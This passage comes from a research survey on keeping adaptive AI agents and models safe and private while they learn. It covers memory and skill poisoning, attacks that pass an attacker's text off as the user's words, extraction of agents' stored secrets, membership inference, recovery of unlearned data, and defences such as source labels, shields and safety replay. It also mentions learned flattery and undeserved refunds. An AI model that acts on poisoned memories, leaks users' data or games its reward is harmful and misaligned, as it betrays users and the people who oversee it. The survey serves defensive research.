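An obvious defence is to record the source of every memory so that the agent can check the source's authority, but agents often lose this information when they condense a conversation into notes. For example, an agent may save "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user said so or the agent read it in somebody else's report, although only the user's own statement should allow it to update their profile.

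Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the agent to act on it. They tried seven methods of writing memories, most adapted from existing memory systems, with each of seven language models.

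In 48 of the 49 combinations, the agents stored some unauthorised claims with more authority than their source justified. The remaining combination saved no unauthorised claims. On average, the agents saved 26% of the unauthorised claims and gave about two-thirds of the saved ones unjustified authority. Because only the source differed within each pair, these results are direct experimental evidence for the survey's main claim.

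When Zhan and colleagues told agents only to keep the claim, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told the agents to record who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The agents kept about as many claims in both cases.

Labelling memories by their source worked better still. Zhan and colleagues' system finds the message that best supports each memory and labels the memory according to who sent that message. A user's message can authorise an action, but a tool's output can do so only if the user approves. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The share of authorised tasks that the agent completed barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. Both completion rates were low partly because the test also counted a task as failed if the agent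 had never saved the information it needed.

Zero in 350 cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. More importantly, the attackers in this test could not pose as the user or alter the record of who sent each message. In the office assistant example, an outsider took over a staff account, so the label would have marked the false address as authorised. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack in which the harness itself presented an attacker's text to the model as the user's own words. Automatic reviewers rated the proposed actions as high-risk but approved them because the user appeared to have asked for them.

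Records of origin can also show whether the evidence for a new skill comes from several independent sources. According to the survey, one experimental check of this kind blocked all 25 harmful skills whose evidence came from a single group of contributors. The check would be less effective against attackers who coordinated several groups.

### Permission to store and permission to act

A source label does little good if the agent ignores it when acting. The survey therefore separates permission to store an item from permission to act on it. It suggests several levels of influence. An agent might read a memory as background, use it in a plan, use it to fill in part of a tool's command, or treat it as authority for an action. A web page's claim about the user's address could then inform a conversation without changing where the agent sends a parcel.

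Nobody appears to have tested the full set of levels, but there are results for narrower versions, such as Zhan and colleagues' labels and MAPLE-Guard. MAPLE-Guard checks memories when agents write, retrieve or share them. The survey reports that these checks reduced attack success from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another.

Permission can also become outdated. A user might allow an agent to make payments, and the agent might then learn a new skill that changes how it chooses suppliers. Under a proposed scheme called state-bound authorisation, the user's permission specifies which changes to the agent it remains valid after, and the most that the agent may ever do with it. A mathematical proof shows that the agent cannot expand its own authority, provided every action passes through a trustworthy monitor. No one has yet tested whether developers could set sensible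 limits in practice.

Another approach is to block harmful actions as they happen. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HARD, a defence that examines successful attacks, identifies which part of the harness should have stopped them, and uses a language model to rewrite that part. On test cases it had not learned from, attacks through poisoned memories succeeded 6.7% of the time and attacks through poisoned skills 10.2%. Against three hand-designed defences, these attacks and two kinds of prompt injection had success rates of 13% to 66%.

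HARD also raised the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed while under attack, from 56% to 86% with poisoned memories and from 52% to 92% with poisoned skills, so it was not simply refusing more tasks. But the poisoned items were already in place when each test began, so the tests measured whether HARD blocks harmful actions, not whether it keeps poisoned items out or removes them. HARD is itself adaptive, because it learns from failures. Ruan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot modify the harness, but an attacker who could influence those failures might be able to weaken it.

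Simply warning the model is less effective. When Kim and colleagues instructed agents to verify skills and resolve conflicts between them, the agents gave fewer harmful replies, but they refused more often and kept storing harmful skills.

### Quarantine and removal

An agent can also quarantine each update until a person or program has checked it. OpenClaw's queue shows that this can keep new skills from taking effect, but there is no comparable evidence on how well users judge the queued skills. Someone who sees dozens of proposed skills a day may start approving them without reading the code.

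The survey suggests an automated check in which developers run the agent with and without the proposed update on a fixed set of tests. They would reject an update that made the agent skip a confirmation or use a tool more freely, even if it improved the agent's work. The survey gives no test results for this check. It also describes a quarantine for EVOMAL that lets only skills signed by a trusted curator into the library. The quarantine assumes that nobody can forge the signature, and it does not repair copies the agent has already made.

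Removing bad information is harder than quarantining it because the information spreads. Suppose an agent reads a false bank account number for a supplier, saves it as a memory, copies it into a team document and writes an invoicing skill that uses it. Deleting the memory leaves the document and the skill unchanged. SkillJack, another attack in the survey, exploits this with a harmful skill that keeps working after someone deletes the records the agent learned it from.

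To remove the memory and everything the agent made from it, an operator would first block the agent from using the memory, then trace those items, correct or delete each one, and repeat the request that had exposed the problem. Deleting the memory first could destroy the evidence needed to find the items. Tracing also requires the agent to have recorded what it used to make each item, and a summary that merges twenty conversations may not preserve that.

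Very little evidence shows that such a clean-up works. The survey compares 12 groups of evaluations and finds none that directly tests restoring an agent to a safe state or verifying that a deletion was complete, and only two groups provide partial evidence for each. The closest result comes from SafeEvolve, which repairs unsafe skills and retires those that remain too risky. Agents did not retrieve the retired skills again, but the tests did not check everything the agents had derived from them.

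Operators will also be unable to inspect or repair some copies, such as an email the agent has already sent or a file on somebody else's computer. The survey therefore recommends that they report which copies they repaired and tested, and which they could not inspect.

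## What do learning systems reveal about the people they learn from?

An adaptive system can reveal personal information even if nobody has tampered with it. Its answers may show that a particular person's record was in its training data, or reproduce the record's contents. Updates add to the risk, because someone who compares a model before and after an update can work out what the new data contained. Agents with long-term memories can also leak those memories directly. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users of automated machine learning for *AutoML in The Wild* and identified privacy as one of the users' three main problems, along with poor transparency and limited customisation.

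### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

The simplest attack relies on models usually making smaller errors on examples they were trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and, if the error is low, guesses that the record was in the training data. But some records are easy even for models that weren't trained on them. A stronger attack, LiRA, accounts for this by training many comparison models, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then checks which group the target model more closely resembles.

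Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. When the target model had seen each text once and the amount of text suited the model's size, as in typical large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training repeatedly on the same text made the attack more successful, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts from late in training also tended to be easier to identify than earlier ones.

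Both findings are worrying for adaptive systems, which update on recent data and sometimes train on a small amount of it several times. *SOFT* (2025) examined Pythia language models after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). Some attacks reached an AUC of 0.9, and even a single pass over the data caused significant leakage.

An attack with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the candidates it flags when members are rare. Suppose an attack recognises 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. With 1,000 of each, it flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so 91% of those flagged are members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so about nine in ten of those flagged are non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell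 substantially under realistic proportions of members when the target model generalised well to new data.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found that different attacks identify largely different members of the training set, so a developer who tests with only one may underestimate the risk.

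### Data extraction

In data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce its training data. Researchers commonly test for this by giving a language model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains.

A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on Wikipedia. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of training passages, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably predicted rather than memorised.

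Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members, of which 713 were members. They could not extract any of those with meaningful probability, and the easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer therefore needs to test for both kinds of leak. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that an overall membership score can hide leakage concentrated in a few records, so developers also need to look at individual records as well as averages.

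### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, £40,000. Another person joins, and the company publishes the new average, £41,000. Neither figure reveals anybody's salary, but together they show that the newcomer earns 11 × 41,000 − 10 × 40,000 = £51,000.

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, use a similar argument about averages to explain why updates leak information. To attack a model, someone looks for records on which the error fell sharply between two versions, since those were probably in the update. In one experiment, they trained a model on 1,000 pictures of clothes and then updated it with ten more. An attacker who could query only the new version identified the added pictures with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. An attacker who could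 query both versions reached 79%. That accuracy fell to 70% when the update contained 320 pictures, presumably because each one had less influence.

An attacker can also find out when a record entered the data. After eight updates to an image model, the best attack correctly identified whether a picture had been added and, if so, in which update, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With a medical model, the date could suggest when somebody became ill. Jagielski and colleagues also found that abrupt changes in the data created a higher risk than gradual ones. This is a problem for adaptive systems, which are often updated because the data has changed abruptly.

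Comparing language models can reveal whole sentences. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics added. They searched for phrases that had become more likely, using the score

score = Σ [p_new(token) − p_old(token)]

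where each probability depends on the tokens before it. Starting from the word "Turkey", the search ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the new model alone did not place it in the top 10,000.

An attacker may not need to steal the old version of a model to compare it with the new one. If a company fine-tunes a public model on its employees' emails, anyone can download the original. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that comparing a fine-tuned model with a base model helps to recover the fine-tuning data. The method modestly outperformed two earlier ones, by about 10% and 6% on average. It assumes that the attacker already knows at least part of each question or answer.

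In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' experiments, adding harmless text to an update did not reliably hide the sensitive text, but showing users only some of the model's predictions made the attack less effective. These results matter for a service like Composer, which gives an attacker several new versions a day to compare. But its customers cannot download the weights, and each update draws on many people's sessions, so one person's contribution may be hard to isolate. The experiments above used far smaller models and updates, and do not show how much such a service leaks.

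### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about one person, whatever attack they use. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes a certain person's data. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here ε is a privacy limit, unrelated to the exploration rate that shares its symbol, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including the person can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely. An attacker who was 50% sure that the person's data was there can become at most 52.5% sure after studying the model.

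To achieve differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each person's data can change the model, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining influence, which generally makes the model less accurate. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked models trained this way, they found that protection was strong when ε was small but only modest when it was large.

### A year of daily updates

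Suppose a health app retrains its model every day on all the data collected so far, and each release satisfies ε = 0.1. A record from the first day goes into all 365 releases, and each one gives an attacker a little more evidence. Adding the daily limits gives a limit for the year of 365 × 0.1 = 36.5. This limit is practically meaningless, since e^36.5 is about seven quadrillion.

A result called advanced composition gives a tighter limit, because an attacker is very unlikely to get the most revealing possible result from every release. For k releases and an extra failure probability δ′, the total is

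ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 365, ε = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the two terms are 10.04 and 3.84, totalling about 13.9. That is much lower than 36.5, but it still allows a result to become about a million times as likely. This limit describes the worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower. However, Jagielski and colleagues found that in some settings the worst-case limits were within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of what their attacks revealed.

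The app can do better by reusing noisy sums. Suppose each day it publishes the total number of side effects users have reported since the start of the year. It could calculate noisy subtotals for blocks of 1 day, 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on, and add these to get each day's total. The total for day 365 would combine blocks of 256, 64, 32, 8, 4 and 1 days. The blocks can be arranged as a tree, with single days at the bottom and the whole period at the top.

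Blocks of the same size do not overlap, so a record enters at most one subtotal of each size. A tree that covers 365 days has blocks of ten sizes, from 1 to 512 days, so each record enters at most ten subtotals. If each subtotal satisfies ε = 0.1, adding the ten values gives a total ε of 1 for the year.

The daily totals are also more accurate. Each total combines at most eight subtotals, so with the usual noise for counts, its typical error is at most about 40 reports. Adding fresh noise to each of the 365 totals instead, under the same yearly limit of 1, would give a typical error of about 516 reports. Developers can use the same method to train a model, because the model's weights are a running total of their starting values and every change since.

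The tree calculation assumes that each person contributes one record. Someone who reports a side effect every day for a year contributes 365 records, and the limit on what these reveal together is 365, which is too high to protect anyone. If the app accepts at most five records per person, the limit is 5. The limit also depends on whether the app reuses old data. If each update used only that day's records, the limit for the year would be 0.1 for a person who contributed once and 36.5 for one who contributed every day.

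People also appear in records that others contribute. If five colleagues mention somebody's epilepsy to an office assistant, a cap on that person's own messages does not limit what the system learns about them.

### Federated learning and replay

The parameter changes that participants send in federated learning can reveal their data almost exactly. For example, a simple model might multiply a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and add a constant. When it trains on one patient, the gradient for each weight is the model's error signal multiplied by that weight's input, and the gradient for the constant is the error signal alone. If the three gradients are 10.4, 28 and 0.2, the server can divide the first two by the third to find that the patient is 52 and has a blood pressure of 140.

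With many patients, the server receives only an average of their gradients, so the division gives a blend of their data. An attacker can instead guess a set of inputs, calculate the gradients they would have produced, and adjust the guess until those gradients match the ones received. With text, the gradients can also show which words a participant used. *TRACE* (2026), a paper mainly about deleted data, describes several such attacks on language models. One, LAMP, uses a second language model to steer the search towards fluent text. Another exploits the structure of the model's attention layers to recover inputs exactly.

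Cryptographic methods can hide each participant's change to the model by showing the server only the total. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) considers other defences, including adding noise, limiting the size of each change and training fewer parameters. It warns that these can also stop the model from learning what it should.

Replay in continual learning keeps a store of old examples, and anyone who can open the store can read them without attacking the model. Replay also trains the model on those examples repeatedly, which probably makes them easier to identify from its answers. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half of a dataset instead of once on all of it, the AUC of an attack that identifies training examples rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

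### Extraction from agents' memories

An agent with long-term memory is supposed to repeat what people have told it, so the difficulty is making sure it tells only the right person. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted made-up secret codes in 500 chat histories. They then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, by asking what the agents remembered about the user, and by posing as developers who needed a copy of the memory. They also measured how often the agents answered ordinary questions about the user correctly.

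| What the agent stored | Model | Ordinary questions answered | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 73% |
| Key facts | Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 29% |
| One-sentence summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 27% |
| The user's own words | GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 28% |
| One-sentence summaries | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts instead of full messages cut extraction by about 60% and made the agents only slightly less useful. The benefit may be smaller for real secrets, because a summary of a person is more likely to keep a fact like "has epilepsy" than a random code.

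When Gemma stored full messages, retrieving more of them for each question helped both users and attackers. As the number of retrieved items increased from one to six, correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and extraction rose from 47% to about 90%.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which a compromised tool, such as a search service, draws out an agent's memories whenever the agent uses it, so the attacker does not have to question the agent directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes membership inference against memories, in which an attacker asks several questions to test whether the agent has stored a particular item.

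Ordinary programming mistakes can expose memories too. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live service that stores memories for groups of agents. An agent with a low trust level could read a record from another group, because the service checked only which customer the request came from. After a fix in May 2026, the same kind of request failed all 36 times.

Further training can also make a model reveal more of the information in its context. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, could substantially weaken its tendency to withhold sensitive details while leaving its general abilities largely intact. An update could therefore make an agent reveal more of its memory even if the update contained no personal data.

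### Deleting what a system has learned

Privacy law may entitle the employee with epilepsy to ask the company to delete the message about the medical form, but deleting it will not remove any summaries, notes or weight changes that the assistant has already made from it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 chat histories. When they deleted only the original text, the secret codes could still be recovered from key-fact summaries in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. Gemma's rate was the same without any deletion. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting the secret from every copy, and replacing it with a redaction mark each reduced the rate to zero.

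This is encouraging evidence that a system can clean up derived memories if it has a record of where they are. But the test checked only for exact copies of a code, so it would not detect a paraphrase such as "takes medication for seizures". Information may also survive in forms other than text, and *MemLeak* (2026) tests whether an agent can recover a retracted fact from images it has kept. A background process that reviews old chats, like ChatGPT's, could also recreate a deleted memory if the original chat remains. According to *HEAMS* (2026), few benchmarks test whether users can see, correct or delete what a memory system holds about them.

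A record is hard to remove from a model's weights because no particular weight holds it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a large language model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training updates on the unwanted text so that the model becomes worse at predicting it.

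Approximate unlearning can expose the text it is meant to remove. TRACE reconstructs deleted text from a model's weights before and after the deletion. It first finds the tokens whose internal representations changed, which narrows the search to words in the deleted text. It then builds sentences from them, favouring those that are likely under the old model and unlikely under the new one. After unlearning by gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, it recovered 95% of deleted question-and-answer pairs word for word. A version that narrowed the search the same way but ranked the sentences using only the old model recovered 29%.

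These models had trained on the deleted text several times, which made it easier to recover. With a smaller model, exact recovery was 84% after six passes through the data and 51% after four. An attacker who could see only the two versions' output probabilities, and not their weights, recovered 58% after six passes and 28% after four.

Exact retraining greatly reduced TRACE's success, but *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can still leak deleted text. The attacker knows the first half of a deleted passage and uses the model's old and retrained versions to predict the rest. On a set of test documents, using a small model called Phi-1.5, the attacker recovered 0.4% of the passages exactly from the retrained version alone and 10.1% from the old version alone. Combining the two raised this to 22.4%, so retraining helped an attacker who had access to the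 old version.

Developers often keep old versions so that they can undo a bad update. Those copies still contain the deleted data, so developers need to restrict access to them and eventually destroy them. They cannot do this for an open-weights model that people have already downloaded.

Information can also return to a model after approximate unlearning. *FIT to Forget* (2026) lists "relearning", in which further training recovers erased knowledge, as a threat and warns that compressing a model may also restore some of that knowledge. TRACE tested one kind of compression, removing half of a model's weights after it had unlearned some text, and found that the model's perplexity on that text fell from 16.07 to 5.07. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better, so the large drop suggests that unlearning had hidden some of the information without removing it.

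Relearning is a particular problem for adaptive systems because they keep training after the deletion, and later conversations may contain the deleted fact or something closely related to it. A model that passes a deletion test on the day of the request could therefore fail it a month later. The developer can detect this by repeating the test after further updates.

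## How can a system be kept safe while it learns?

For a system with a narrow job, such as heating a building, researchers have methods that guarantee some form of safety while it learns. Each guarantee depends on a precise definition of harm and on assumptions about the world. Nobody has a complete definition of harm for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the methods available for them mostly make unsafe changes less likely or easier to reverse.

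### Limits on expected cost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but a large enough reward elsewhere will outweigh the penalty. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each and what may happen next, and gives every step both a reward and a cost. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that solves

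maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, J_C(π) is its total expected cost, and d is the limit.

Suppose the program that heats a care home may let a bedroom fall below 16°C for an average of at most two hours a month. A policy that leaves the room cold for two hours every month meets this limit, but so does one that leaves it cold for one full day and night each year.

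Many methods meet safety limits only once learning has finished. For example, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, under certain technical assumptions, its algorithm converges to the best policy that satisfies every constraint. That is enough for a system that trains in a simulator, but if it trained in a real care home, any violations during training would affect the residents.

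Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the expected cost after every update by restricting how far each update can move the policy. Let s be the permitted size of an update, γ the discount factor (which gives later costs less weight), and m the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choices make in any situation. The expected cost can then exceed the limit by at most

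√(2s) × γm / (1 − γ)²

With s = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so here the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible total. A stricter form of the update never exceeds the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical. The practical algorithm enforced its constraints on simulated robots, which is better evidence for it than the bound.

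### Shields

A shield checks a learning system's actions and blocks any that could lead it to break a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer writes the rule in a formal language that can express statements about time, such as that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the environment and works out which actions leave the system able to stay safe whatever the environment does next.

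The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice. Either way, the guarantee covers the learning period as well as the finished policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that a shield treats the policy as a black box. The guarantee therefore still holds when the policy changes, which makes shields well suited to adaptive systems. The heating program could keep trying random settings that are safe.

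The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment covers everything that can happen. Suppose a bedroom loses at most 1°C an hour and the heating takes two hours to have any effect. To keep the room at 16°C or above, the shield has to turn the heating on by the time the room falls to 18°C. If somebody leaves a window open, which the designer's model did not include, the room might lose 3°C an hour. The shield will still follow its rule and turn the heating on at 18°C, but the room will reach 12°C before the heating has any effect.

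### High-confidence updates

A third approach accepts an update only if strong statistical evidence shows that the new policy is good enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum level of performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. For each update, the chance of accepting a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

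For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version of the test. With n independent trials, the lower bound on the candidate's true average is

observed average − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the current policy averages 0.80, the candidate averages 0.83 and δ is 0.05. After 1,000 trials, the margin is 0.039 and the lower bound on the candidate's average is about 0.791, so the algorithm rejects the update. The candidate may already have been better, but there was too little data to confirm it. After 4,000 trials with the same average, the margin is 0.019 and the lower bound is about 0.811, so the algorithm accepts the update. Confirming a gain of 0.03 takes about 1,700 trials, while confirming a gain one-tenth as large takes about 166,000.

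Thomas and colleagues can also test a candidate policy without running it. They use records of what happened under older policies, giving more weight to those in which the candidate would have been more likely to take the same actions. They can then reject a bad candidate before it controls anything, avoiding the harmful exploration that testing it on real people would involve. On a standard simulated task, where a weak car has to climb a hill, their most cautious test approved improvements after 900 recorded attempts. The three tests they tried on this task wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%.

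The method assumes that the future will resemble the data. This is a problem for adaptive systems, which are often updated because the world has changed. The guarantee also covers only the score. If a chatbot were scored by its average user rating, a version that flatters users could pass the test with high confidence.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to protect

Constrained Markov decision processes and shields need a formal description that, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models. Ruan and colleagues describe the possible failures of language model agents as impossible to list fully in advance. The heating program has a thermometer and a few dozen settings, so a designer can specify which combinations of temperature and setting are unsafe. The office assistant produces text, and the same sentence can be safe one day and dangerous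 the next. For example, sending medical forms to an address is safe only if the nurse still uses it, and a shield could check this only if it already had the right address.

Narrow shields are still useful. The company could stop its assistant from giving out any address outside the company's email system. This would have blocked the outsider who wanted the forms, but not the clerk who supplied a closed mailbox or a departmental mailing list.

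High-confidence testing transfers more easily because it requires only a score. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied it to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used people's judgements of which of two responses was worse to train a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. They then trained each language model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a limit. Finally, they tested each model on held-out prompts and kept it only if they could be confident that its average harm score was acceptable.

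The method was allowed a failure rate of 10% and returned no unsafe models in 30 trials. This barely supports the guarantee, since 30 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. The trials also did not show whether the test would reject a bad candidate, because every candidate passed. GPT-4 compared the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to 100 new prompts with those of an earlier method that lacked the guarantee. It judged the Llama model's responses less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

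The guarantee limits the average score the cost model assigns, not actual harm. A model can pass while giving a few very harmful answers, or many answers whose harm the cost model doesn't recognise. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts stay similar after release, but acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to evade detection.

### Replaying safety examples

Replay, the common protection against forgetting, can also help preserve a model's refusals if the stored examples are about safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, December 2025) tested six continual learning methods for this purpose.

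They started with base versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma (2 billion). They gave each model safety training on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then trained it on one of three tasks: school maths, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing code. The table shows how often Llama 2 then gave unsafe responses to harmful requests, according to an automated judge.

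| Training method | After maths | After code | After maths with 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | Not tested |
| LwF | 2.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

DER, which did best overall, stores harmful requests with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During later training, it penalises the model for moving away from those scores. There were 5% as many stored examples as new ones, and cutting their number from 250 to 50 raised the share of unsafe responses in the poisoned maths test only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

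A-GEM uses its stored examples to compute a gradient for safe behaviour, h, and compares it with the gradient for the new task, g. If g · h is negative, the next step would make the model less safe, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part by subtracting ((g · h) / (h · h)) × h from g. For example, if g is (3, −1) and h is (0, 1), the product is −1 and A-GEM changes g to (3, 0). The model still learns the task, and the step has almost no effect on its behaviour on the stored safety examples. A-GEM did worse when the new data contained harmful examples, probably because learning those examples directly opposes refusing harmful requests.

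The other two methods in the table store no safety examples. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safe behaviour, while LwF keeps the model's internal responses to the new data close to the original model's. LwF appears to work well when 10% of the examples are harmful, but its rate of unsafe responses jumped to 55.6% at 20%. DER's rate rose to only 4.8% at 30%. LwF's reported rates are identical for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

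Replay with DER reduced the share of maths problems that Llama 2 solved from 24.8% to 22.0%. After training on the poisoned tasks, the model also refused 9–16% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with DER, compared with about 1% with ordinary training.

These results support replay for a single update, but Alssum and colleagues did not test a long series of updates. The models they tested are old and had received fairly little safety training. Replay also protects only the behavior its examples cover. Replaying refusals would not have prevented the flattery in GPT-4o or the undeserved refunds that Shao and colleagues' customer service agent learned to give.

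### Choosing less disruptive training data

A developer who has no safety examples to replay can instead leave out the training examples most likely to damage safe behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, identify these by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the model. Their method first discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on those whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, keeping a fifth of each batch.

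Three models were trained on four tasks in sequence: following general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe responses, averaged over the four training stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
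| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The comparison with random selection suggests that the benefit comes from which examples the method chooses and not just from using fewer. The models also learned the tasks at least about as well as with ordinary training. Average task scores rose from 59.1% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5 and from 54.2% to 58.1% for Qwen3, and barely changed for Llama. However, the method needed 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, at 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

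The most disruptive examples had harmless content and short answers. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary instructions, answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the medium-gradient group. Many of the large-gradient examples asked the model to classify something or give a short factual answer. The models tended to write at length, so training on a one-word answer pulled them strongly away from their usual behaviour. This method may therefore discard the examples most needed by a company that wants short answers.

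The models still lost some safety. In a separate test on the same set of harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models gave unsafe responses 2.1% and 3.2% of the time. The method also does not use the content of the examples, so if most of a batch taught the same bad behavior, the examples nearest the median would probably teach it too.

### Keeping some parts fixed

Another approach is to train only part of a system. LoRA, a common training method, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. O-LoRA adds a new set for each task and keeps its changes at right angles to earlier ones, so that tasks interfere less. It was the second-safest method on all three models that Bach and colleagues tested, though Qwen2.5's average task score fell from 59.1% to 55.7%.

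Freezing a model's original weights is not enough to keep it safe while it learns. Alssum and colleagues and Bach and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so even their ordinary training left the original weights unchanged. The models still lost many of their refusals, because the weights that LoRA adds alter the output just as effectively. Freezing every weight and letting an agent learn only through memory is not enough either. SE-Agent learned this way, and its refusal rate was much lower.

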